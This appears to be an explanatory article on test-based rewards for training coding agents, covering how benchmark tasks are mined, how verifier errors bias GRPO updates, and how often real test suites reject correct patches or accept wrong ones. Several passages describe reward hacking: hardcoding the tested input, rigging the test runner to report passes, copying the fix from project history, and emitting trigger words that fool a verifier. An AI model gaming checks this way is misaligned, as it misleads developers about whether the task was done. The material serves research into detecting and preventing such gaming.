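# Test-Based Rewards for Training Coding Agents: How They Fail and How They Are Defended

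## How a test run becomes a training reward

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands in a terminal, edits code and submits a change to a software project. Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the model is updated to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For coding tasks, the score usually comes from tests, which are small programs that call the project's code and compare the result with the expected one. A change that passes every required test earns a reward of 1, and any other change earns 0. A reward that comes from running the agent's code is called an execution reward.

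The verifier is whatever determines whether a solution is correct. In the simplest case, it is just the tests. A patch is a file that lists which lines of code to add and remove. A rollout is one complete attempt by the agent at a task. In *FC-SWE* (2026), a training method for software agents, a rollout starts from the repository's original state and ends with the verifier's result on the submitted patch. A trajectory is the recorded steps of a rollout.

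### From pull request to task

Writing thousands of tasks by hand would take too long, so developers mine them from GitHub, the website that hosts much of the world's open-source code. When users find a bug in a project, they open an issue describing it. A programmer then proposes a change to the code, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it if they accept it. Careful programmers include tests in the pull request. The issue can then serve as the task, the merged code as a reference solution, and the tests as a way to grade an agent's attempt.

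*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) turned this habit into a benchmark, which tests models rather than training them. It started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed test files. Trial runs narrowed these to 2,294 tasks. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) still describes this method as the starting point for later benchmarks, and model developers now use it to produce training tasks. *GLM-5* (2026), for example, reports more than 10,000 environments built from issues and pull requests in nine programming languages.

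SWE-Universe, a pipeline from Alibaba's Qwen Team, applies the procedure at its largest scale. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the pipeline was built, and the Qwen Team's later paper *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes its use as a source of rewards. The pipeline takes a merged pull request with a linked issue, and a language model splits the change into a fix patch, which repairs the source code, and a test patch, which adds or alters tests. (Jimenez and colleagues made the same split more crudely, by looking for words such as "test" in file paths.) The issue text becomes the task description. The fix patch serves as the gold patch, the human-written reference solution, which the agent does not receive during training.

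Next the pipeline restores the repository to its state before the fix and prepares a container, a package of operating system, libraries and code that should run the same way on any machine. The same language model, now acting as the building agent, applies the test patch, installs whatever the project needs and writes a script named `evaluation.sh`. The script's exit code, which is zero if the tests pass and another number if they fail, is the reward. The script usually runs the tests from the pull request, but if those have no convenient entry point, the building agent may write its own test, so some tasks reward an agent for passing a test that no maintainer has read. Chen and colleagues started with about 33.3 million pull requests and ended up with 807,693 tasks from 52,960 repositories.

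### Two groups of tests and one check

Jimenez and colleagues sorted each task's tests by running them twice, once before the gold patch and once after it. A fail-to-pass test fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code, so it bears on whether the bug is gone. A pass-to-pass test passes both times, and its job is to catch a patch that breaks something that used to work. The rule for grading a submission is then

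R(patch) = 1 if every fail-to-pass and every pass-to-pass test passes, and 0 otherwise.

The grader counts a test as failed if it is missing from the output, and it also counts a patch that it cannot apply to the code as a failure. The median SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. The result therefore depends heavily on the one fail-to-pass test, because the other 51 would mostly pass even if the agent did nothing. In the standard set-up, the agent does not see these tests, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. It works from the issue text and the old code.

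A task must pass a validity check before it enters the pool. With the test patch applied, the verifier must fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is added. In SWE-Universe, the building agent has two tools that switch the repository between these two states. If its verifier script gives the wrong result in either state, the agent sees that result and rewrites the script. This loop raised the share of successful builds from 82.6% to 94% on a set of held-out pull requests.

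The check establishes that the container works and that the tests fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code. But it examines only the empty patch and the gold patch, and guarantees nothing about the thousands of others an agent will write in training. Chen and colleagues give an extreme case, in which the building agent writes a script that only searches the source files for a piece of text that the gold patch adds. This script fails on the old code and passes on the new, as required. But it would also accept a patch that contained the expected text alongside broken logic, and reject a correct repair that was worded differently. The model behind the building agent therefore also inspects every script during the build and rejects those that search text instead of running code.

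Real tests can have a milder form of the same problem. *SWE-Factory* (2025), another pipeline of this type, calls tests "error2pass" if they fail before the patch because they cannot run at all, for example, because they call a function that only the gold patch creates. An agent that fixes the bug but names the function differently gets no reward. Jimenez and colleagues removed tasks whose logs showed such errors, since the issue text seldom specifies these names. Even so, *The Verification Horizon* concedes that the fail-then-pass check ensures only "executability and basic discriminativeness", not that the tests match the instructions.

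### From a verdict to an update

A language model produces text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, picking each token partly at random according to probabilities learned in training. The same model will therefore try different ways of fixing the same bug. Reinforcement learning uses this variety by sampling several rollouts, scoring each one, and making the tokens in the better ones more probable, so no human has to demonstrate the right steps.

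"Better" needs a standard of comparison. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), typically trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops that network and compares each rollout with the others on the same task. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the idea in terms of the value of an answer relative to its peers. If a group has K rollouts with rewards R₁ to R_K, the advantage of rollout i is

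A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ,

where μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ their standard deviation. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to σ so that the division never fails. The update raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how far a single update can move the model.

Suppose eight rollouts attempt one task and two pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If only one had passed, its advantage would have been about +2.65. A rare success on a hard task therefore affects the model's update more than a common success on an easy one, which is desirable when the success is real.

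When all eight pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reward from such a group provides no training signal, even when the attempts differ in quality. An agent that found the faulty file and nearly repaired it scores the same as one that searched aimlessly. To avoid such groups, Chen and colleagues filter out tasks that are too easy or too hard for the model before training starts. *SETA* (2026), a project on agents that work in a terminal, gives partial credit instead. Its reward is the fraction of tests passed, plus a bonus of 0.2 for passing them all, and this change raised the share of tasks with useful variation in reward from 49% to 86%. Partial credit depends even more on the quality of the tests, because each one now has to measure a separate piece of progress,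 so the SETA developers removed tests for anything that the instructions did not state.

The tests also produce a reward only once, at the end of a rollout that may take a hundred steps, and the same advantage applies to every step. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists this among the main difficulties of the field, because the reward doesn't distinguish the step that solved the problem from the steps that wasted time.

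*DeepSWE* (2025), a joint project of Together AI and the Agentica team, is a useful example because its developers published the whole training recipe. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, on about 4,500 tasks. Each round ran eight rollouts on each of 64 tasks, using 512 containers in parallel. A rollout earned a reward of 1 if its patch passed a selected sample of fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. After 200 rounds with this binary reward, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a curated set of 500 SWE-bench tasks, had risen from 23% to 42%.

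The developers also found that giving one verdict for a whole rollout could reward useless steps. An agent could stumble on a correct patch early, keep editing random files, and still collect the reward, so training reinforced the aimless editing too. They therefore excluded from the update any rollout that hit a limit on time, steps or length before the agent chose to submit. Their version of GRPO also omits the division by σ. Such variations are common, and some developers use a different algorithm. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a coding model trained with a form of PPO on tasks that its developers had checked with the same two groups of tests. The choice of algorithm affects how a verdict changes the model but cannot correct a wrong verdict.

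### Why tests, and what they stand in for

Tests are one of several possible sources of reward. In their survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) distinguish rewards from tools such as compilers and tests, rewards for similarity to a reference answer, and rewards from a learned model that scores the output. Similarity takes little compute to measure, but rewarding it penalises a good repair that looks unlike the reference patch. For resolving issues, Masud and colleagues recommend execution as the main reward wherever tests exist, with the other rewards in supporting roles.

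The case against learned judges comes mostly from experience. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because models had exploited them during large-scale training, and because retraining them takes computing power. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that language models grading agents favour long, fluent, confident answers and tend to give credit for failed attempts that the agent describes as successful. A test runs the code, so the agent's account doesn't affect the result. Rerunning the test on the same patch normally gives the same result, and an automated pipeline can produce hundreds of thousands of such tests.

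Running tests during training can require keeping 512 containers running. Early confidence in tests also went too far. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) called rule-based checks "resistant to manipulation or exploitation", with LeetCode contest problems as one of its examples. In that setting, the model submits one program and a separate machine grades it. An agent with a terminal, a copy of the repository and perhaps a network connection has many more ways to get a passing grade.

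The deeper limitation is that a test suite is only a proxy for what the user wants. The maintainers may have settled details of a fix in a private conversation, or relied on a project convention that isn't in the issue. The tests also check only a few outputs for a few inputs. *The Verification Horizon* describes unit tests as scalable and relatively robust, but says they cover only a small part of the user's intent. Masud and colleagues note that a program can meet its functional requirements and still be insecure, slow or hard to read. This gap might be tolerable in an occasional evaluation, but it matters more in training, which reinforces whatever raises the reward, including code that passes the tests without doing what the user wants.

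### Four ways to a wrong reward

A verifier can accept a wrong solution, which is a false positive, or reject a correct one, which is a false negative. An execution reward then reinforces the wrong solution in the first case and withholds reward from the correct one in the second. Four faults can corrupt the reward, and one small invented bug can illustrate them all.

An app for sharing restaurant bills has a function that splits a total, in pence, among a number of people. An issue reports that splitting £10.00 among three people gives 333, 333 and 333, losing a penny. The gold patch assigns the leftover pennies one at a time, starting with the first person. The fail-to-pass test calls the function with 1000 pence and three people, and checks that it returns 334, 333 and 333.

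An incomplete test can pass a wrong patch, which is a false positive. For example, an agent might write a patch that adds one penny to the first share whenever the division leaves a remainder. The patch passes the test, but splitting £11.00 among three people leaves two pennies over, and the app still loses one of them. The same test can also produce a false negative. A patch that gives the spare penny to the last person fixes the bug as the issue describes it, but scores 0.

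*Flaky tests.* A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on another with the same code. Suppose a pass-to-pass test requires the app to save a bill within a tenth of a second. On an overloaded machine, a correct patch would fail this test, producing a false negative. Flakiness can also produce a false positive. If the fail-to-pass test drew a random total each time, the one-penny patch would pass whenever the remainder was 0 or 1.

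*Leaked answers* let an agent pass the tests without debugging the code. If the container still holds the project's later history, the agent can print the maintainers' fix and copy it. The model may also have seen the fix in its training data and reproduce it from memory. The patch is correct, so the passing verdict on the code is correct too. But the reward reinforces retrieval when the developers meant to reinforce debugging, and *The Verification Horizon* counts an agent's use of such shortcuts as a false positive at the level of behaviour.

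An agent can also pass the tests by gaming them. If the issue gives the example of splitting £10.00 three ways, the agent might add a line that returns 334, 333 and 333 pence for that input only, and leave the rest of the function unchanged. Or it might change the test runner to report every test as passed. Both produce false positives, and both are reward hacking, which means getting the reward without doing the intended task. Copying the fix from the project's history is also reward hacking, even though the copied code works.

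## How reward errors change what the model learns

Training averages over many thousands of rollouts, so an occasional wrong verdict might do little harm. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a study of reward hacking, describes two accounts in the research. One holds that reinforcement learning is robust to false positives and that any cheating was already present in the model before training, while the other holds that training amplifies the cheating. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers have studied different kinds of error.

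### Random errors

Suppose the verifier makes its mistakes at random. Let p be the share of rollouts that are truly correct, a the false-positive rate (the chance that a wrong solution passes) and b the false-negative rate (the chance that a correct one fails). A rollout can earn the reward by being correct and passing, which has probability p(1 − b), or by being wrong and passing anyway, which has probability (1 − p)a. Adding the two gives

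average observed reward = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p.

If a quarter of the rollouts are correct, wrong patches pass at a rate of a = 0.1, and correct patches fail at a rate of b = 0.2, the average reward is 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.275. This is close to the true success rate of 0.25, so the errors are hard to notice from the average. But more than a quarter of the passing patches are wrong (0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 out of 0.275).

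The update depends on the difference between correct and wrong rollouts. A correct one earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1, so the difference is 0.7, where a perfect verifier would give 1. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean, which removes the constant a. A correct rollout ends up 0.525 above the mean instead of 0.75, and a wrong one 0.175 below it instead of 0.25. Both figures are 70% of their clean values and have the same sign as before. Random error has weakened the signal without changing its direction. (Dividing by the standard deviation changes the scale a little more.)

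The factor 1 − a − b is called Youden's index, or J. If a + b is more than 1, J is negative, which means wrong solutions pass more often than correct ones and training makes the model worse. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived this threshold and tested it by training a small Qwen model on Python tasks with artificial errors in the reward. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. They also concluded that when J is positive, noise affects only the speed of learning, so a noisy run would reach the accuracy of a clean one with enough training.

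That second conclusion looks too optimistic. Many training recipes penalise the model for drifting away from its starting point. Noise weakens the effect of the reward but not of this penalty, so the two balance at a lower accuracy. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) proved in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that longer training does not close the gap. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this directly on school-level maths problems, and the loss of accuracy persisted even with many more rollouts per problem. Training budgets are finite in any case, and within them two verifiers with the same J can do different amounts of damage. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports that at J = 0.3, the models that Rad and colleagues trained scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives,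 compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows a and b can undo the bias with arithmetic. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, proposed two ways to do it. Their backward correction replaces each reward r with

(r − a) / (1 − a − b).

With the numbers above, a pass becomes 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and a fail becomes −0.1/0.7, or about −0.14. A correct rollout now averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, as they would under a perfect verifier. The formula also converts the overall average of 0.275 to the true rate of 0.25. However, the correction makes rewards more variable. If a + b were 0.9, a pass and a fail would be ten points apart, and each remaining verifier error would change the model a lot.

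The forward correction instead reweights the terms of the update, and it needs only the false-negative rate b. It can weight a pass by b and a fail by b − 1, here 0.2 and −0.8. A correct rollout then averages 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and a wrong one averages 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. Training pushes down only the wrong solutions, which raises the share of correct ones. The developer doesn't need to know the false-positive rate because it affects only the size of the penalty on wrong rollouts. To estimate b during training, Cai and colleagues had a small language model recheck some of the answers that the main verifier had rejected.

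Either correction has to come after GRPO's normalisation. If a developer corrects the raw rewards first, subtracting the mean removes the shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes the rescaling, so the advantages are unchanged.

Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 in maths experiments where the verifier rejected correct answers written in certain formats. With real verifiers, it gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over an ordinary rule-based reward. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated both error rates from labelled examples, applied a similar correction to learned reward models, and gained up to 6.7 points on maths and 1.5 on code.

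Uniform noise makes the update smaller, and a correction makes it larger again. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the correction by Cai and colleagues as effectively a change in learning rate. Test suites are harder to correct for because their errors are seldom uniform. A test that requires a particular function name rejects every correct patch that uses another name, so b may be close to 1 on one task and close to 0 on the next, and an average would be wrong for both. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the wrong reference answers were the model's own typical mistakes, and the forward correction failed even with the true error rates.

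### Errors within one group

The averages don't show how a wrong verdict affects a single update. Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts on one task, rollouts 1 and 2 produce correct patches and rollout 3 produces a wrong one. The tests accept the patches from rollouts 1 and 3 but reject the one from rollout 2.

| Rollout | Patch | Verdict | Advantage | Advantage with a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
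| 1 | correct | pass | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| 2 | correct | fail | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 3 | wrong | pass | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 to 8 | wrong | fail | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The update reinforces the wrong patch that passed as strongly as the correct patch that passed, and it penalizes the correct patch that failed as strongly as the five wrong patches that failed. Correct rollouts still have a higher average advantage, at +0.58 against −0.19 for wrong ones. The difference of 0.77 is a third of what a perfect verifier would give. This matches the formula, since one of the six wrong patches passed and one of the two correct patches failed, and 1 − 1/6 − 1/2 = 1/3.

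A developer who looked only at the rewards would see two passes out of eight either way. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves in general that even the complete training record does not help detect wrongly accepted answers, and that it can leave the true success rate impossible to determine. Developers therefore have to check a sample of solutions by other means.

A single false pass has its greatest effect on a task the model can't yet solve. If all eight patches in a group are wrong but one passes because of a flaky test, that patch gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as any lone success among eight, and the others get −0.38 each. With a perfect verifier, the group would cause no update. At a false-positive rate of 0.1, the chance that at least one of eight wrong patches passes is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%.

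The DeepSWE developers left out the division by the standard deviation, which reduces the lucky rollout's advantage to 0.875 (its reward of 1 minus the group mean of 0.125). Other methods make the problem worse. *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown* (Budianu and Bejar) studies an algorithm that weights each success by (N − K)/K, where K of N rollouts pass. If one rollout in eight passes, it gets a weight of 7, but if two pass, each gets 3. A single mislabelled success on a hard problem therefore receives the largest possible weight.

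### Errors the model can learn to produce

If a flaky test passes wrong patches at random, a different wrong patch benefits each time, so the resulting updates have no consistent direction and mostly cancel over many groups. The updates don't cancel this way when the error depends on a feature of the patch, because the model can produce that feature again. Egashira and colleagues call such errors systematic. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the model can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce it.

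Suppose a share x of the rollouts on a task use an exploit that passes with probability e, while the rest attempt the task honestly and pass with probability h. The mean reward is xe + (1 − x)h. The expected reward of an exploiting rollout exceeds that mean by

e − [xe + (1 − x)h] = (1 − x)(e − h).

This is positive whenever e is greater than h. Training therefore reinforces the exploit whenever it passes more often than honest work.

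An exploit that passes 60% of the time scores below average on an easy task where honest attempts pass 90% of the time, so training discourages it. On a hard task where honest attempts pass only 5% of the time, the same exploit scores far above average and training encourages it. Some exploits, such as the bill-splitting patch that handles only the tested input, pass almost every time, so honest attempts can at best match their scores.

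The false-positive rate, a, also changes during training because it depends on which wrong patches the model writes. If 1% of the model's wrong patches initially use a reliable exploit and no other wrong patch passes, an audit before training would measure a at 0.01, and the verifier would look excellent. As the exploit spreads, a rises towards 1. Eventually every rollout in the group passes, and the model stops learning from that task.

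Training can reinforce an exploit only after the model tries it. If an exploit occurs in 1% of rollouts, about 8% of groups of eight rollouts will contain at least one. A rare exploit also spreads slowly at first, which gives the model time to improve at honest solutions and close the gap between e and h.

### Experiments that vary the verifier

Researchers have tested these predictions by changing only the verifier in training, but not yet with agents working in repositories. Gupta and Joshi's survey found no training studies of verifier error in agentic tasks. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

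The study closest to software engineering also gives the best evidence that moderate noise does little harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems with three unit tests each, and the reward was the fraction of tests passed. In the main experiment, they inverted every test result in randomly chosen groups. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the score on held-out problems stayed within one percentage point of the clean run. The loss was about two points at 30%, and the score fell substantially at 40%. The validation set had only 90 problems, and the confidence interval at 20% noise ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

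Inverting a whole group is also an unusually mild error. It reverses every advantage in the group, so at 20% noise, correct updates still outnumber reversed ones four to one. When Plesner and colleagues instead inverted individual rollouts at a rate of only 10%, the final score fell from 0.884 to 0.863. Inverting individual test results at the same rate lowered it to 0.852. They ran each of these two settings only twice, but such independent errors resemble flaky tests more than inverting a whole group does. They also resampled the noise each time a problem came up, so it never created a persistent gap in the tests that the model could learn to exploit.

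They then replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.871, against 0.900 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.704. Performance in that run peaked early, then declined while the judge's rewards kept rising. This pattern is consistent with reward hacking, but there was only one run per judge, which is not enough to establish it.

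Training on maths appears to tolerate even more reward error. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72% on a standard maths benchmark, against 76% with clean rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed. Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment in which completely random rewards, which have J = 0 and should teach nothing, raised another Qwen model's score on the same benchmark by 21 points. Researchers still disagree about why, but possibly the model had seen the benchmark during its earlier training. Tolerance measured with Qwen models on old benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about other models and tasks.

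Naturally incomplete tests can be fairly harmless too. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on ordinary and repaired tests for short Python problems. The incomplete tests raised the training reward by about 8 points and left accuracy on held-out problems almost unchanged. The share of rewards going to wrong programs did not grow over 800 steps, so in that setting the model apparently found no repeatable trick for passing the tests.

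Egashira and colleagues trained two models on sums of decimal numbers, starting with a perfect verifier and deliberately adding one fault at a time. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% mostly delayed learning, as did most systematic false negatives, even extreme ones. When the verifier rejected every answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to confuse the language detector by repeating English words.

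Systematic false positives did lasting damage. In one run, the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to start with that word, kept doing mostly correct arithmetic, and levelled off at 64% accuracy, against 86% with a clean verifier. In another run the word was "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model had learned to write Python-like code and then an arbitrary number, so each reward for the word also reinforced a way of answering that didn't work.

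To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured how often each trigger phrase appeared before training and whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average. Common phrases led to collapse if they tended to appear in worse answers and to a plateau if they tended to appear in better ones. Rare phrases that tended to appear in worse answers became even rarer, which the simple comparison of e and h does not predict. The initial error rate was a poor predictor of the final result. In one run where the verifier accepted answers close to the correct one, accepting near misses on only one side of it lowered the initial false-positive rate but made the final result worse.

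Replacing the faulty verifier with the perfect one on every tenth training step was enough to make learning delayed rather than plateaued. Preventing a collapse required the perfect verifier on every second step, and even then the model usually kept producing the trigger.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, let the model find an exploit on its own. In each task, the model read descriptions of some trains and had to write a rule that picked out the eastbound ones, such as "it carries a red car". The ordinary verifier checked only whether the rule labelled the given trains correctly, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. A stricter verifier renamed the trains before checking, so these lists failed while real rules still passed. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with each verifier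 and otherwise identically.

In the run trained on the ordinary verifier, the ordinary and stricter scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the ordinary score kept climbing while the stricter one levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. In the run trained on the stricter verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

Finished models took these shortcuts mostly on hard tasks, as expected. Across all the models that Helff and colleagues tested, 40 shortcuts occurred in the easier ten levels and 458 in the harder ten, though one small model, GPT-5 Nano, accounted for 331 of the 458. Shortcuts also increased with more training. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took none in 1,000 tasks, while Olmo 3.1, which had the same set-up but longer reinforcement learning, took 13.

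## Tests that accept wrong patches or reject correct ones

In those experiments, researchers chose the verifier's errors, whereas the errors in real training tasks arise because the tests were written for another purpose. A maintainer who writes a test for a bug fix already has the fix, and needs the test only to show that it works and to fail if somebody later breaks it. The test doesn't have to accept other correct fixes or reject wrong ones, because another programmer usually reviews the code before the project merges it. A training pipeline uses the tests without that review. The resulting errors are systematic, since the same patch gets the same wrong verdict every time the task comes up.

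### Behaviour that no test checks

A wrong patch passes when no test exercises the behaviour it gets wrong. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example from flipt, an open-source tool for switching software features on and off. The task was to add a cache, which saves results for the program to reuse. The tests covered only what happens when the cache runs into an error, so a cache that never saved or found anything would pass.

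More often, a wrong patch handles the reported case but breaks related behavior. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch to pandas, a Python library for data analysis, that passed every test but ignored an option called `into`. Pass-to-pass tests catch such damage only if the project already had a test for the affected behavior.

### Tests that are too narrow or too wide

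OpenAI distinguishes two ways a test can reject a correct patch. A narrow test enforces an implementation detail that the task description leaves open. A wide test checks for functionality that the description doesn't request.

OpenAI's example of a narrow test is the SWE-bench task pylint-4551. Pylint checks Python code and includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. The task is to make these diagrams show the code's type hints. The maintainers' fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by name, although that name does not appear in the issue description. If an agent makes the diagrams work without a function of that name, the import fails and none of the tests in the file can run. Jimenez and colleagues had filtered SWE-bench for errors of this type, but the task still ended up in the human-screened Verified set.

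The example of wide tests, sympy-18199, comes from a library for symbolic mathematics. Its function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. If p divides a, x = 0 is a solution, but the function left it out. The pull request fixed this and two other issues with the function, and its tests cover all three, but the description given to the agent covers only the missing zero. OpenAI found that models often fixed that issue correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

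A test can also be too narrow because it requires one particular output. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a task from Django, a framework for building websites, in which a date field crashes if a user submits an enormous year. The test requires the repaired code to return exactly the text "0-0-0". A patch that returned the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

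Occasionally the test is wrong. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes another flipt task in which the project had implemented "is not one of" so that it behaved like "is one of". The maintainers later corrected this, but according to the post, the benchmark had copied the original tests, which a correct implementation fails.

Zhang and colleagues recorded what such tests reward during training. One pandas task was to add a warning when programmers use a feature that the project plans to remove. The issue doesn't specify the wording, but the hidden test requires the maintainers' exact sentence. All eight rollouts in one group added a warning. The two that reproduced the sentence passed, and four others failed only because they worded it differently, so the update favoured reproducing the sentence over making the requested change. OpenAI notes that models that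 have seen a fix in training do better on tests like this. In a task from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, 30 of 40 rollouts made the requested change but received no reward because the test was too wide. The only rollout that received a reward had gone beyond the request.

### How often tests reject correct patches

The best-known figure comes from OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, in which reviewers judged 59.4% of 138 problems to have serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked any fault they found. Narrow tests accounted for 35.5% of the 138 problems, wide tests for 18.8%, and other faults for 5.1%.

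These percentages correspond to about 82 flawed problems: 49 with narrow tests, 26 with wide tests and seven others. OpenAI audited only problems that a model kept failing, and tests that reject correct patches can cause such failures, so these tests will be more common in the audited group than in the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are about 16% of all 500. That figure is a minimum, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems, and a test that accepts o3's solution may still reject another correct one.

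Aggarwal and Hu gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the description and tests for all 500 tasks in the set, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. Both models answered no for 117 tasks, or 23%. On a separate collection of tasks that people had already assessed, the pair flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of those without. Correcting for these error rates barely changes the 23%, since the missed tasks and false alarms roughly cancel. The collection consisted of clear cases, though, so nobody knows how accurate the pair is on borderline ones.

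Their results also show how much OpenAI's choice of problems matters. The two models flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best public submissions had solved, and 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those submissions had solved.

To check the flags by running code, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen the strict requirements in the flagged tests, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only fail-to-pass tests. Of these, 61% passed. Some were probably wrong, because loosening any test lets more patches through. When they forced Claude to loosen tests that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed patches also passed. The higher pass rate for flagged tests supports the flags, but 61% is an upper limit on the share of the regraded patches that were correct.

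SWE-Bench Pro is a newer benchmark that was meant to avoid these problems. Its 731 public tasks come with written requirements in addition to the issue, and OpenAI recommended it in February as a replacement for Verified. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and OpenAI reviewed them in two ways. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public set). Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarises these results as about 30%.

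This 30% is a share of the whole public set, so it is comparable to the 16% and 23% figures for Verified, not the 59%. It leaves out any faults in the 445 tasks that the filter let through. "Broken" covers both accepting wrong patches and rejecting correct ones. The engineers judged weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so in only 4.1%. Other tasks had misleading instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one in which the instructions called for a single space but the hidden test expected two.

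Dan and colleagues, who revised SWE-Bench Pro for its developer, Scale AI, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66%. This share is much higher than OpenAI's, but it includes defects in the machinery around the tests, such as a script that ran a project's entire test suite when only a few tests counted. Such defects were the main problem in 247 tasks. In 141 tasks the tests required something that the instructions did not state, in 15 they contradicted the instructions, and in 34 they left part of the change unchecked or checked incidental details. These total 190 tasks, or 26%, which is close to OpenAI's estimate. Aggarwal and Hu's two models flagged 35% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks for overly strict tests alone, but the researchers could not measure the false-alarm rate on this benchmark because they had no tasks from it that were known to be sound.

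Terminal-Bench 2.0 needs a similar breakdown. This benchmark sets agents 89 varied tasks in a terminal, and its developers had reviewed the tasks and tried to cheat on them before release. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, still found defects in 28 of the 89, or 31%. Instructions and tests disagreed in 57% of those 28, which is 16 tasks, or 18% of the benchmark. In one, the agent had to speed up a database query, and the tests also required it to leave the database file unchanged to the last byte, which the instructions had not said. The other defects came from outside software that had changed since the release, or from limits on time and memory that were too tight. (Some tasks had more than one defect.)

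The disagreements between instructions and tests had the largest effect on scores. Repairs, mainly to the tests, raised the pass rates of five tasks from at most 15% to more than 50%. These five tasks accounted for about 63% of the total change in pass rates across the repaired tasks. Some of Buchanan and colleagues' other repairs lowered pass rates by removing credit for wrong solutions.

### How often tests accept wrong patches

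Researchers have to examine passing patches to find false positives. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), a study of SWE-bench, summarises two early attempts. In one, researchers read 251 patches by an agent based on GPT-4 and found that 12.75% were wrong but had passed. In the other, an average of 7.8% of the passing patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified were wrong.

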